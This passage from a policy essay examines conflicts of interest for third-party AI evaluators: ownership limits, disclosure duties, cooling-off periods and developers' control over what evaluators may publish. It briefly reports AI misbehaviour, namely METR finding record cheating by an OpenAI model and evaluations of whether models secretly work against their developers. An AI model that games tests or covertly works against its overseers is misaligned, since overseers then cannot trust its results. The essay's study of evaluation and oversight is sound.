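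| EU AI Act (notified bodies) | No | The authority decides | Yes, if it affects the conditions for approval | Authority may withdraw approval and must review certificates |
| EU code of practice | No, because the evaluator must be external | No percentage | No | No rule |

### A proposal for verification organisations

Kalkar and colleagues published their paper in November 2026, after Connecticut approved a pilot programme for verification organisations and California passed SB 813. They want several separate bodies to run the verification system. An oversight body would decide which organisations qualify, while a fund administrator would collect mandatory fees from AI companies and choose and pay the evaluator for each job. A company could object to an evaluator for a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but it could not pick one it expected to be lenient.

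The paper adopts a recusal rule for conflicts of interest from earlier work by Stosz and colleagues. Evaluators would have to withdraw from assessing a company if they or an immediate family member directly held its shares. Verification organisations also could not sell advice or repairs to the companies they assess. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 similarly stopped financial auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients. Accenture would find it hard to comply with the ban on advisory work if the rule covered whole corporate groups.

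The oversight body would regularly review each organisation's controls on conflicts of interest. It would examine some assessments at random, along with important ones and any that had prompted credible complaints. If it found serious or repeated faults, the organisation would get no new assignments while the body reviewed its status. The body could also order further tests at the organisation's expense or revoke its status.

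The proposal does not cover the acquisition of a verification organisation. Recusal works when one evaluator owns shares and a colleague can take over, but not when a developer buys the whole organisation, because every colleague then works for the developer. The proposed fund would help somewhat, since it could stop assigning the organisation work that involved its owner. But the fund's administrator would first have to know who the owner was, and the proposal does not require the organisation to report a sale.

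Two of the authors, including Rumman Chowdhury, work at Humane Intelligence, which provides evaluation services and might seek this status, so the authors have some stake in how such a system develops. Their proposal would still place heavy demands on such companies.

### Percentages and grades in other fields

The European Union sets numerical limits for credit rating agencies. Under its regulation as amended in 2013, an agency must disclose when a shareholder with at least 5% of the agency also holds at least 5% of a company it rates. If both holdings reach 10%, the agency may not issue a new rating of that company. If it has already rated the company, it must immediately disclose the conflict and consider whether to withdraw or redo the rating. The same percentages apply when the rated company owns part of the agency.

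These limits address shared ownership of the kind Kedia and colleagues studied at Moody's. The regulation also prevents an investor with 5% of one agency from holding 5% of another. It exempts diversified funds that have no significant influence and agencies in the same corporate group. A similar rule for AI would stop one investor from buying into several evaluators that appear to be competing sources of evidence. Ownership of AI evaluators is harder to supervise because most are private, whereas large investors in listed companies usually have to publish their holdings.

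In May 2025, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted ownership rules for the laboratories that test phones and other electronic devices before they go on sale in the United States. The FCC will not recognise a laboratory if a company or government body on its list of security risks owns 10% or more of it. Laboratories must also report every owner that holds at least 5%. That September, the FCC began proceedings to withdraw recognition from seven laboratories that it linked to the Chinese government.

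The FCC's rule addresses national security, not manufacturers' interest in good test results, but its design could be useful for AI. Laboratories must report stakes at half the level that would disqualify them, so the regulator can see when an investor is approaching the limit. An AI regulator could put developers and their parent companies on the list of barred owners.

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, sorts these bodies into three types and sets no percentage limits on ownership. Type A bodies are fully independent of the companies that make, supply or use what they inspect. They may share an owner with such a company only if that owner cannot influence the result. Type B bodies are a separate part of a larger organisation and inspect only for that organisation. Type C bodies also belong to an organisation that makes or uses what they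 inspect, but they may work for outside customers if they keep inspection and production responsibilities separate.

Under such a scheme, an acquired evaluator could keep working under a label that indicates less independence. Haize Labs, which now serves the companies owned by Beacon, would resemble Type B. A developer's subsidiary that also tested competitors' models would be closer to Type C. A law could accept only Type A evaluators for mandatory audits. The labels would help readers only if someone verified them, and few AI customers would know what the letters meant.

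### A fund that owns part of both companies

An investment fund might own 8% of an evaluator and 6% of a developer that the evaluator is about to assess. Whether a legal limit on ownership applies in this case depends on the threshold it sets.

| Rule | Fund's holdings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban if an investor owns any part of both | 8% and 6% are both above zero | The evaluator may not do the assessment |
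| Disclosure if both holdings are at least 5% | Both are above 5% | The evaluator may do it but must disclose the shared owner |
| Ban if both holdings are at least 10% | Both are below 10% | The evaluator may do it |

If a fund owned 8% of an evaluator and 6% of a privately held developer, the 5% and 10% rules for European credit ratings would together allow the evaluator to assess the developer and require that readers be told about the fund. The Illinois rule might not cover this arrangement, because the evaluator and the developer would own no part of each other. Illinois would know about the fund's stake in the developer but might never learn about its stake in the evaluator.

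Similar percentage holdings can also differ greatly in value. Suppose the evaluator is worth $400 million, as Vals AI was in August 2026, and the developer is worth $500 billion. The fund's 8% of the evaluator is worth $32 million, and its 6% of the developer is worth $30 billion. If a critical report reduced the developer's value by 0.2%, the fund would lose $60 million, almost twice the value of its stake in the evaluator. Yet the fund owns a larger percentage of the evaluator than of the developer, and both holdings are below the 10% limit.

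If a stricter law banned assessments whenever both of the fund's holdings reached 5%, the fund could comply by selling either just over 3 percentage points of the evaluator, worth about $12 million, or just over 1 point of the developer, worth about $5 billion. It would almost certainly sell the evaluator's shares, which would remove the conflict but force the evaluator to find a new investor.

A threshold also needs rules on how to count holdings. Two funds under the same manager could each hold 4% of the evaluator and avoid a 5% limit unless the law added their shares together. Like a change-of-control clause, the law should take account of board seats and vetoes.

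### Northrop Grumman's sale of TASC

Ownership limits can lead a company to sell a business it already owns. Northrop Grumman built weapons for the US military and also owned TASC, which advised the government on weapons and intelligence programmes. TASC could therefore advise on a programme that its parent wanted to build.

In May 2009, Congress passed the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act, which required the Pentagon to tighten its rules on conflicts of interest in major weapons programmes. With limited exceptions, a contractor that gave technical advice on a programme, and its affiliates, would be barred from taking a large part in building the weapon. In November, Northrop agreed to sell TASC to two investment firms, KKR and General Atlantic, for $1.65 billion.

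The law allowed Northrop to keep TASC and choose between advising and building in each programme, but this would have reduced the work available to both businesses. The Pentagon issued its detailed rules in December 2010, a year after the sale, so the prospect of stricter limits was enough to make a sale attractive.

A law could put similar pressure on a developer that owned an evaluator by disqualifying the evaluator's audits of any developer. But the developer might not get a good price for the evaluator. TASC had about 5,000 employees and large government contracts, so it was valuable to an owner that built no weapons. An evaluator whose other clients had left after the acquisition might have little to sell. If the law also set a deadline for the sale, buyers could wait for the price to fall.

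A sale also can't undo what happened while the developer owned the evaluator. The developer's engineers might have seen the test questions, and some of the evaluator's staff might have moved to the developer's own teams. A regulator that required a separation would need to have the test sets replaced and check that enough staff were leaving with the evaluator. It should also check whether the buyer owns part of another developer, as an investment firm might.

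### Cooling-off periods in law

Limits on ownership do not stop a developer from hiring an evaluator's staff. A cooling-off period can partly address this. Charnock and colleagues suggest including one in contracts for embedded assessments, mainly to protect the developer's secrets. A law could apply such a period to every evaluator, including those whose contracts lack one.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting firm may not audit a listed company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or another top financial officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the new audit began. An individual auditor may still take such a job, but the company must then use a different accounting firm for a time. This design would work even in California, which limits non-compete contracts.

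A cooling-off rule could backfire in AI. A developer that disliked a strict evaluator could hire one of its researchers, then cite the cooling-off period as a reason to replace the evaluator. In financial auditing, the rule covers only a few senior jobs, which limits this tactic. An AI law could require a regulator or a fund administrator to choose the replacement, which would prevent the developer from picking a lenient evaluator, though it could still remove a strict one.

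Such a rule would also have to cover researchers and engineers, since they are the people developers most want to hire. The more people it covers, the more often an ordinary job change would disrupt an assessment. One solution would be to cover only people who led an assessment of the company in the previous year.

### The case for a ban and its costs

The best argument for banning developers from owning evaluators is that an owner's influence is hard to detect. Researchers might need decades of model releases to measure a moderate bias, and firewalls do not remove the owner's interest in the result. Regulators can check who owns a company far more easily than whether its staff tried hard enough to find a dangerous capability. A ban would also keep evaluators available to competing developers, who would have good reason to stop using an evaluator that a rival had bought.

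Evaluators can get money from sources other than developers, as Vals AI and METR have shown, which weakens the objection that a ban on developer ownership would cut off capital. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, though it accepts free use of models from several of those developers, according to MINT Lab. A ban would still affect investors who never intended to give a developer control, because developers are among the most likely buyers of their stakes.

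Banning developers from buying evaluators could make it harder for evaluators to raise money for expensive tests, because investors would expect a lower sale price. In an invented example, investors think an evaluator has a 20% chance of being bought by a developer for $1 billion, a 30% chance of being bought by someone else for $600 million, and otherwise no value. The expected sale price is $380 million. If a ban rules out developers, and someone else pays $600 million in half of the cases where a developer would have bought the evaluator, the expected price falls by more than a third, to $240 million. Evaluators that rely on donations would not have this problem.

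The shortage of experts is a more serious constraint. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with the staff of frontier companies. Connecticut's pilot programme will approve at most five verification organisations, so disqualifying one after a purchase could remove a fifth of the list. A developer that could not buy an evaluator might also hire its best people instead, and the evaluator would then lose its team without receiving the proceeds of a sale.

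Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* reports that many existing evaluators have business relationships with companies whose systems they might assess. Chowdhury told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" because the field is not yet fully developed. A law that disqualified evaluators for any financial tie could leave too few to carry out the audits it required. That is a good reason to restrict ownership first, because it affects fewer evaluators than fees and other business do.

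The objections are much weaker against a narrower rule, under which developers could still buy evaluators and use them for internal testing, but an acquired evaluator could no longer carry out mandatory audits or call its work independent. The ban should cover audits of any developer, as it does under Article 31 of the EU AI Act, because a developer also gains from harsh reports on its competitors. For investors who own part of both an evaluator and a developer, the European shareholding limits for credit rating agencies are a reasonable starting point, with a lower limit for those with a board seat or a veto.

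The rule would also have to cover what happens when an evaluator is sold. The evaluator could lose its official status as soon as it signed a sale agreement with a developer, and the regulator could reassign its unfinished audits. Another evaluator would need to review any audits of the buyer completed in the previous 12 months, since the two companies may have been negotiating during the audits.

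## Duties to disclose ownership and conflicts

Limits on who may own an evaluator work only if someone knows who owns it, so these limits need a duty to disclose owners. The duty could also cover stakes too small to ban, and it would let customers, readers and rival developers decide how far to trust the evaluator's results.

### What an evaluator should disclose

Existing guidance is clearer about money and working relationships than about ownership. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer or deployer of the system they test. Readers can then judge whether they need further independent tests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting all support, including free access to models, and flagging any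 from a company whose product is being evaluated. It also recommends recording who had authority over the design, analysis and publication. That record is especially useful after an acquisition, because a list of shareholdings doesn't show who can block a report.

The table shows one way to turn these principles into duties that cover ownership. Its 5% threshold comes from the European rules on credit rating agencies.

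| What the evaluator discloses | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of 5% or more, and anyone with a board seat or veto | The public | In every report, and within five working days of a change |
| Any stake, option or convertible loan held by a developer | The public | The same |
| Investors with at least 5% of both the evaluator and a developer | The public | The same |
| Fees and free model access from each developer | The public, as a share of revenue; a regulator, in full | Every year, and in each report on that developer |
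| Staff members' shares in developers | The public, by role; a regulator, by name and amount | Before an assessment starts, and in the report |
| Talks about a sale | A regulator, in confidence | Within two working days of a written offer or confidentiality agreement |
| A signed deal | Customers and the public | The same day |

Disclosure rules should cover developers' stakes of any size, because even a small stake can bring information rights, as Anthropic's reported investment in Goodfire might. For other investors, setting a minimum stake for disclosure saves the evaluator from tracing every minor shareholder.

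A client's fees are more informative as a share of the evaluator's revenue than as a dollar amount. A $2 million payment is 4% of revenue for an evaluator that earns $50 million a year, but 40% for one that earns $5 million. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. They doubt that these figures suit frontier AI, which has few developers. If an evaluator's only income were equal fees from five developers, each would provide 20%.

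How much detail to disclose depends on the audience. When discussing sensitive test results, ISED distinguishes between developers, the public, and trusted bodies such as governments, and the same distinction works for personal finances. Readers need to know that an evaluator on the project owns shares in the developer. They don't need that person's name or bank balance, though a regulator may.

### AEF-1 and the equity rules for auditors

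The main voluntary standard is the AI Evaluator Forum's *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, version 1 of which was last updated on December 4, 2025. The Forum's launch event featured speakers from Transluce, METR, RAND, SecureBio and AVERI. According to Adan and colleagues, AEF-1 requires at least open-ended access to query the model and enough time and computing power to explore and repeat tests. Evaluators must also be free to decide the scope, methods and presentation of results.

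Brundage and colleagues report that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, "including financial dependence", and says that payment should not depend on the results. Their description does not mention ownership separately. A developer's 20% stake is plainly a potential conflict, so an evaluator following the standard in good faith would disclose it. But with such a general duty, it is arguable whether an evaluator must disclose that a fund owns 4% of it and 3% of the developer, or that it has received an offer it has not yet accepted.

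Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules for individuals. A lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the developer under audit and should disclose any indirect conflicts. Others involved in the audit may own shares in the developer but should disclose them. The rule for them is looser because many experts on frontier AI hold such shares, often from earlier jobs, and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. Former employees of a private developer may also be unable to sell their shares at short notice.

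Indirect equity is harder to define. For example, an auditor may own an index fund that holds shares in one of the developer's investors. Brundage and colleagues suggest adapting existing rules on auditors' investments but leave the details open. They would also let a developer's recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task when a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people. A subcontractor could then do most of the work while the lead auditor leads in name only. Brundage and colleagues suggest that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings might discourage this.

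These equity rules cover shares in the developer but not in the evaluator, so they would miss a conflict that an acquisition creates. Suppose a lead auditor owns 0.5% of the evaluator she works for, and the developer she is auditing offers $600 million for the whole company. She stands to receive $3 million from the developer without owning any of its shares. If the developer paid in its own shares, she would become a shareholder when the deal closed and would have to give up the lead role, but she might have finished the audit by then. A disclosure rule should therefore also cover staff shares and options in the evaluator, at least while a developer is trying to buy it.

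### How a contract delayed the FrontierMath disclosure

A duty to disclose can conflict with a contract that requires silence. In November 2024, Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems commissioned from more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch did not say that OpenAI had paid for the work. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with no more than 2% for earlier models. Epoch then added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper.

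The omission attracted wide attention only in January 2025, after a user of the forum LessWrong complained that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of its funding, or OpenAI's access to much of the dataset, until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train models on the problems.

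Because of the late disclosure, the mathematicians had to decide whether to contribute without knowing who would own and see their work, and they could not withdraw it afterwards. Readers who noticed the new acknowledgement learned of the tie at about the same time as the o3 score, but they could not check whether OpenAI's access had helped its model. In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and reported a score of about 10%. This result doesn't show that OpenAI misused the problems, because the released model differed from the announced one and the two tests used different settings and sets of problems.

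Epoch publicly explained who owned the problems and who could see them, and promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access from the start. It also prepared a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. When it launched a harder tier of FrontierMath later in 2025, it disclosed OpenAI's funding and withheld part of the new set from the company. These held-out problems are more useful for judging a score than Epoch's promise to contributors.

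According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, confidentiality agreements covered METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, and it had neither the right nor the responsibility to disclose its findings outside the companies. METR now labels its published assessments "Partnership" or "No company involvement", as shown in the list in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Its conflict-of-interest policy also commits it to disclosing in its reports any conflict it could not mitigate.

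Evaluators could avoid Epoch's problem by refusing any contract that requires secrecy about who pays, who owns the test items or who can see them. Charnock and colleagues propose a duty to disclose conflicts. A contract that includes this duty should also state that no confidentiality clause overrides it. Otherwise the developer could use such a clause to block the disclosure.

### Sale talks that have to stay secret

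Suppose an evaluator tests a developer's model in March, receives a purchase offer from that developer on April 10, publishes its report on May 5 and signs the sale on June 20. The developer and the evaluator's managers know about the offer while they discuss the draft, but readers do not. Under a rule that covers only signed deals, the evaluator would not have to disclose anything until more than six weeks after the report.

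Companies have good reasons to keep acquisition talks secret. Many talks fail, and news of them can drive away staff and customers before there is a deal. A developer could also abuse a rule requiring immediate public disclosure by making an offer it does not expect the evaluator to accept, so that the announcement drives away the evaluator's other clients.

The US Supreme Court dealt with part of this problem in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), which concerned a company that had publicly denied merger talks while holding them. The Court said that the importance of such talks to investors depends on how likely the merger is and how much it would matter, and declined to set a fixed stage at which they become important. A company with no duty to disclose could stay silent or decline to comment, but it could not make a misleading denial. An evaluator misleads readers in much the same way if it prints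 "no conflicts of interest" on every report while its managers negotiate with the developer under test. It could instead state in every report that it never comments on possible sales.

European market rules let a listed company delay releasing inside information to protect its legitimate interests, provided that the delay doesn't mislead the public and the company can keep the information secret. The company has to notify its regulator of the delay once it publishes the information. A rule for AI evaluators would need to require notice earlier, because its purpose is to protect reports written during acquisition talks. The regulator could then appoint someone to review drafts about the bidder, or ask another evaluator to finish the work. Only a few officials should receive the notice, and they should not be allowed to trade on it.

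Where no regulator receives confidential notice of sale talks, the evaluator could send a sealed, dated notice to a custodian, who would release it when the parties sign or the talks end. The notice would then show which reports the evaluator wrote while it was for sale. Managers who know this may be more careful, but a sealed notice can't prevent bias before its release.

An individual can recuse themselves without stating a reason. For example, a founder who is negotiating with a developer can leave decisions about its assessment to a colleague. The evaluator should never give public reasons for recusals, because if it explained all the others, readers would guess what an unexplained one meant. When the whole company is for sale, though, the entire organisation would have to withdraw. If the bidder were a competitor of the developer under test, that withdrawal could also reveal the talks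 to that developer.

A deal that closes after testing but before publication can still affect the wording of the report and the decision to publish it. The report should give the dates of the tests, the first contact with the buyer, the signing and the closing. The evaluator should also list every change it made to the draft after that first contact. If the evaluator published reports on the buyer during the talks, it can add a dated note to each one on the day of signing and leave the original text unchanged.

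### Moody's list and Glass Lewis's notes

Moody's publishes a list of rated companies that have links to its directors or to shareholders that have reported owning more than 5% of its parent company. It updates the list once a year and refers readers to it in its rating announcements. Readers can use the list to study all the ties together, but someone reading about one bond has to look for it, and it can be months out of date. Public information about ownership also did not prevent the favourable ratings that Kedia and colleagues measured.

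Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote at shareholders' meetings, belonged from 2013 to 2021 to two Canadian institutions, the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and the pension fund manager AIMCo. These owners also held shares in many of the companies Glass Lewis covered. When one of them had a significant stake in a company, Glass Lewis disclosed the stake in a note in its report on that company. It also kept its owners out of decisions on its voting advice.

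A conflict-of-interest note in a report reaches readers when they are about to rely on the advice. But a pension fund's stake in Glass Lewis didn't by itself show which side the fund favoured in a shareholder vote, so clients could not easily tell in which direction to discount the advice. The direction is usually clearer when a developer owns part of an AI evaluator. An AI evaluator could keep a current public register of all its ties and also include a note on the first page of each report.

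### Whether disclosure works

Disclosure can make biased advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) ran an experiment with 147 students and six jars of coins. Some students, the estimators, saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned money for guessing its value accurately. The others, the advisers, could examine the jars closely and sent the estimators written advice.

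The researchers paid some advisers when the estimator was accurate and paid the others more when the estimator guessed too high. They told only some estimators about the second incentive.

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| High estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| High estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

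Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical, since the gap between the advice and their guesses grew by $2.67. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the average guess still rose by $1.33. The estimators earned less with disclosure, and the conflicted advisers earned more. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. Others may have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

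Later experiments found that the effect depends on the setting. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure fell when the disclosure came from a third party or people could decide in private. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) reported a null result in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict tended to avoid it, and their advice was less biased.

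AI evaluators can make that choice when they decide which investors to accept, so a disclosure rule may do more good before a deal than after it. The pressure of face-to-face advice is a smaller concern here because most people read evaluation reports in private. Advisers in these experiments also had little reputation to lose, whereas an evaluator that exaggerates could be caught by another that runs the same test.

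However, expert readers may ignore a disclosure. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) ran a trial with nearly 1,500 manuscripts submitted to a medical journal, giving some reviewers the authors' conflict-of-interest statements and withholding them from others. The statements made no significant difference to the reviewers' quality ratings. An AI customer who reads that a developer owns part of the evaluator has the same difficulty as those reviewers, because the disclosure does not show how much, if at all, to discount the score.

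*IBIB* (2026), a ranking of eleven business AI systems, discloses that all its authors work for Iterate.ai, which sells such systems, and that several of the ranked systems come from competitors. It also discloses that vendors had no right of reply and that readers cannot check results based on private test material. These unusually frank disclosures may reasonably lead a customer to look for another source, but a customer who has no other source still can't correct the ranking.

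A disclosure is more useful if it comes with a point of comparison, such as results from an evaluator without the same tie. Even when readers ignore the disclosure, rival developers can use it to decide whether to withhold their models from the evaluator, regulators can use it to apply ownership limits, and researchers can use it to look for bias across many reports.

### A specimen statement

In this invented example, the developer Alder owns 20% of the evaluator Cedar, which has tested Alder's model and one from its rival, Birch. An outside custodian would check the disclosure statement before it appeared on the first page of the report.

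> Cedar tested Alder's model A4 and Birch's model B7 for this report. Alder holds 20% of Cedar's shares and votes, appoints one of its five directors and has no option to buy more shares. Alder gains if A4 does well or B7 does badly. Maple Capital owns 12% of Cedar and 6% of Alder. Cedar asked its other owners of 5% or more about their investments, and none reported a stake in a developer. In 2026, Alder paid Cedar $2.4 million, or 15% of Cedar's revenue, and Birch paid $1.6 million, or 10%. Both gave Cedar free access to their models for these tests. No payment depended on the results. The lead evaluator owns no shares in Alder or Birch. Two of the other eight evaluators own Alder shares from earlier jobs there, and neither marked answers. All nine hold options on Cedar's shares. Cedar finished testing on April 20, 2027. It first discussed an investment with Alder on May 3, sold Alder its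 shares on June 14 and published this report on July 1. The custodian has held the test results since April 21 and a full draft since April 30. Appendix B lists every later change and who asked for it. Alder and Birch received the draft on the same day and had five working days to correct factual errors. The director whom Alder appointed did not see it. Cedar's chief evaluator made the final decision to publish. Oak Institute, which has no financial ties to Alder, Birch or Cedar, repeated 50 of the 200 tasks on both models, and Appendix C gives its results. A small difference in Cedar's scores is not enough on its own to justify choosing one model over the other. Cedar never comments publicly on whether it is discussing a sale. It reports any such talks in confidence to the regulator, which can appoint an outside reviewer for reports that Cedar writes during them.

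## Conflicts that remain when the safeguards hold

Even if an evaluator has a sound contract, a firewall, an independent board and full disclosure, its founders may still hope to sell it to a developer. It also needs developers' permission to test their unreleased models. Every evaluator faces these pressures, including those that nobody has bought.

### The hope of being bought

The prospect of a sale can influence founders long before anyone makes an offer. Change-of-control clauses apply only once a buyer has a deal or an option. Even a duty to report sale talks early begins only with a written offer or a confidentiality agreement, so founders who merely think a developer might buy their organization have nothing to report.

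An evaluator's owners can stand to gain more from a possible sale than from any fee. Suppose a founder owns 20% of an evaluator and believes there is a 10% chance that a certain developer will buy it for $1 billion. If publishing a harsh report would halve that chance, it would cost her $10 million on average (5% × $1 billion × 20%). Limiting the developer's fees would not reduce her incentive to withhold the report.

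Such a sale is realistic. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information relayed by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. It has since agreed to analyse models inside OpenAI. None of this is evidence that Goodfire has softened a finding, and its refusal suggests that its founders are not simply waiting for a buyer.

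The studies of Moody's suggest that a rater's judgements can shift with its financial interests without anyone ordering it. This evidence is indirect, because the studies concern shareholders and revenue the agency already had, not the hope of a sale. To test whether that hope influences evaluators, researchers could check how evaluators that developers later bought had treated their eventual buyers in the years before the sale. Favourable treatment would not prove influence, though, because a buyer may have chosen an evaluator whose tests already suited its models.

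The market gives evaluators some reason not to be lenient towards possible buyers. A developer that wants a red team for its own use should prefer one that finds serious faults, and if there are several possible buyers, a report that annoys one may impress another. This incentive is weaker for published reports, which can embarrass a developer however skilful they are.

Removing the founders' chance to profit from a sale to a developer is more reliable, whether through nonprofit status, a special share with a veto or a legal ban on such sales. The narrower rule, which lets developers buy evaluators but ends the acquired evaluators' official status, still lets founders profit. Founders could instead agree to give up part of the proceeds if they sell to a developer they assessed in the previous two years, though investors would probably want a lower share price in return.

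### Investors on both sides

Venture investors share the founders' interest in a sale because they eventually need to sell their shares. Some may also own part of a developer. Anthropic's reported stake in Goodfire links a developer directly to an evaluator, but links through funds are harder to trace. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired Irregular to test how people might misuse their models. A fund with shares in Irregular and in one of those developers would have an interest on both sides of the contract.

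Anyone can do a first check for shared investors by comparing the funding announcements of Irregular, Vals AI or the leaderboard company Arena with those of the developers they test. The announcements seldom give the size of each stake, and they can miss shared investors because funds can also buy shares from employees or invest through separate vehicles.

The effect depends on the fund's whole portfolio. Suppose a fund owns $1 billion of shares in each of two rival developers. A ranking that raises the value of one holding by 1% and lowers the other by 1% leaves the fund no worse off. A report that AI agents in general are unsafe costs the fund $20 million if it lowers the value of both holdings by 1%. Spreading investments across developers can therefore make a fund neutral about rankings while giving it a reason to dislike alarming safety findings.

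Even if an independent board keeps an investor away from drafts, the investor can still decline to join the next funding round, and managers who will soon need money know which findings their backers would rather not see.

### Researchers who may change sides

Researchers at a nonprofit evaluator can't profit from its sale, but hoping for a job at a developer can still make them lenient toward it. Cooling-off rules make them wait before taking such a job, but don't remove this incentive.

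The field is so small that personal ties to developers are hard to avoid. Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR has disclosed that some people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some developers' employees. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, expects the careers of qualified people to cross.

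This could get worse if developers barred evaluators who work inside one developer from working at another at the same time, which they have discussed, according to Reuters. Developers want this rule for their own protection, and it would make leaks to competitors less likely. But an evaluator who spent a year inside one company would then have detailed, recent knowledge of only that company's systems, and that company would be the employer most likely to value it.

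### Access and the right to publish

Developers can limit an evaluation before it starts by giving the evaluator little time. NPR reports that OpenAI and SecureBio agreed on five business days for testing the Astra model before its release, but SecureBio received four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators, indicates that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, says outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

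The right to publish is also in dispute. In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that on October 5 the companies were still asking for strict editorial control. By October 8, Anthropic's position towards some evaluators had reportedly changed. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and one measure under discussion was having employees watch the evaluators work.

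Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators may disclose that it made major redactions.

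The account relies on unnamed sources, but the replies confirm part of it. Under Anthropic's approach, a new evaluator starts with the least freedom and can earn more, which gives it a reason to be careful in its first reports. OpenAI's approach depends on what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A weakness in a model can be both a trade secret and important evidence of risk.

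In June, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post, which still reported that METR had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. OpenAI allowed this unflattering result to be published, but readers can't tell whether its review changed anything else.

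In a later investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR said the redactions covered some of the findings that most influenced its view of the risk. The public therefore received an alarming conclusion without the evidence needed to check it.

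The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the clearest evidence that an evaluator's need for cooperation can affect its report. OpenAI first planned to have the METR and Redwood researchers on site for two days. They spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that nothing important to their conclusions had been removed, apart from OpenAI's redactions of nonpublic information, and that they stood by the findings. They also acknowledged that their wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their decisions on drafting and redaction.

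### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

After the White House accord, OpenAI named four evaluators, and in November it agreed terms with them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and publication. Each evaluator has a different task and conditions.

| Evaluator | Task | Main published conditions |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within that run; a broader test of monitoring still depends on agreement about its scope |
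| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Transluce | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff and may request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
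| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main readers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Transluce has editorial control over its report, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It may ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

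The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. If Transluce finds a dangerous fault in a model that OpenAI uses internally but has not released, it can tell the committee but not the public. METR's study of Anthropic shows how leaving out such models can change a conclusion. Zvi points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had not sped up apart from one jump, but the internal models made the acceleration clear.

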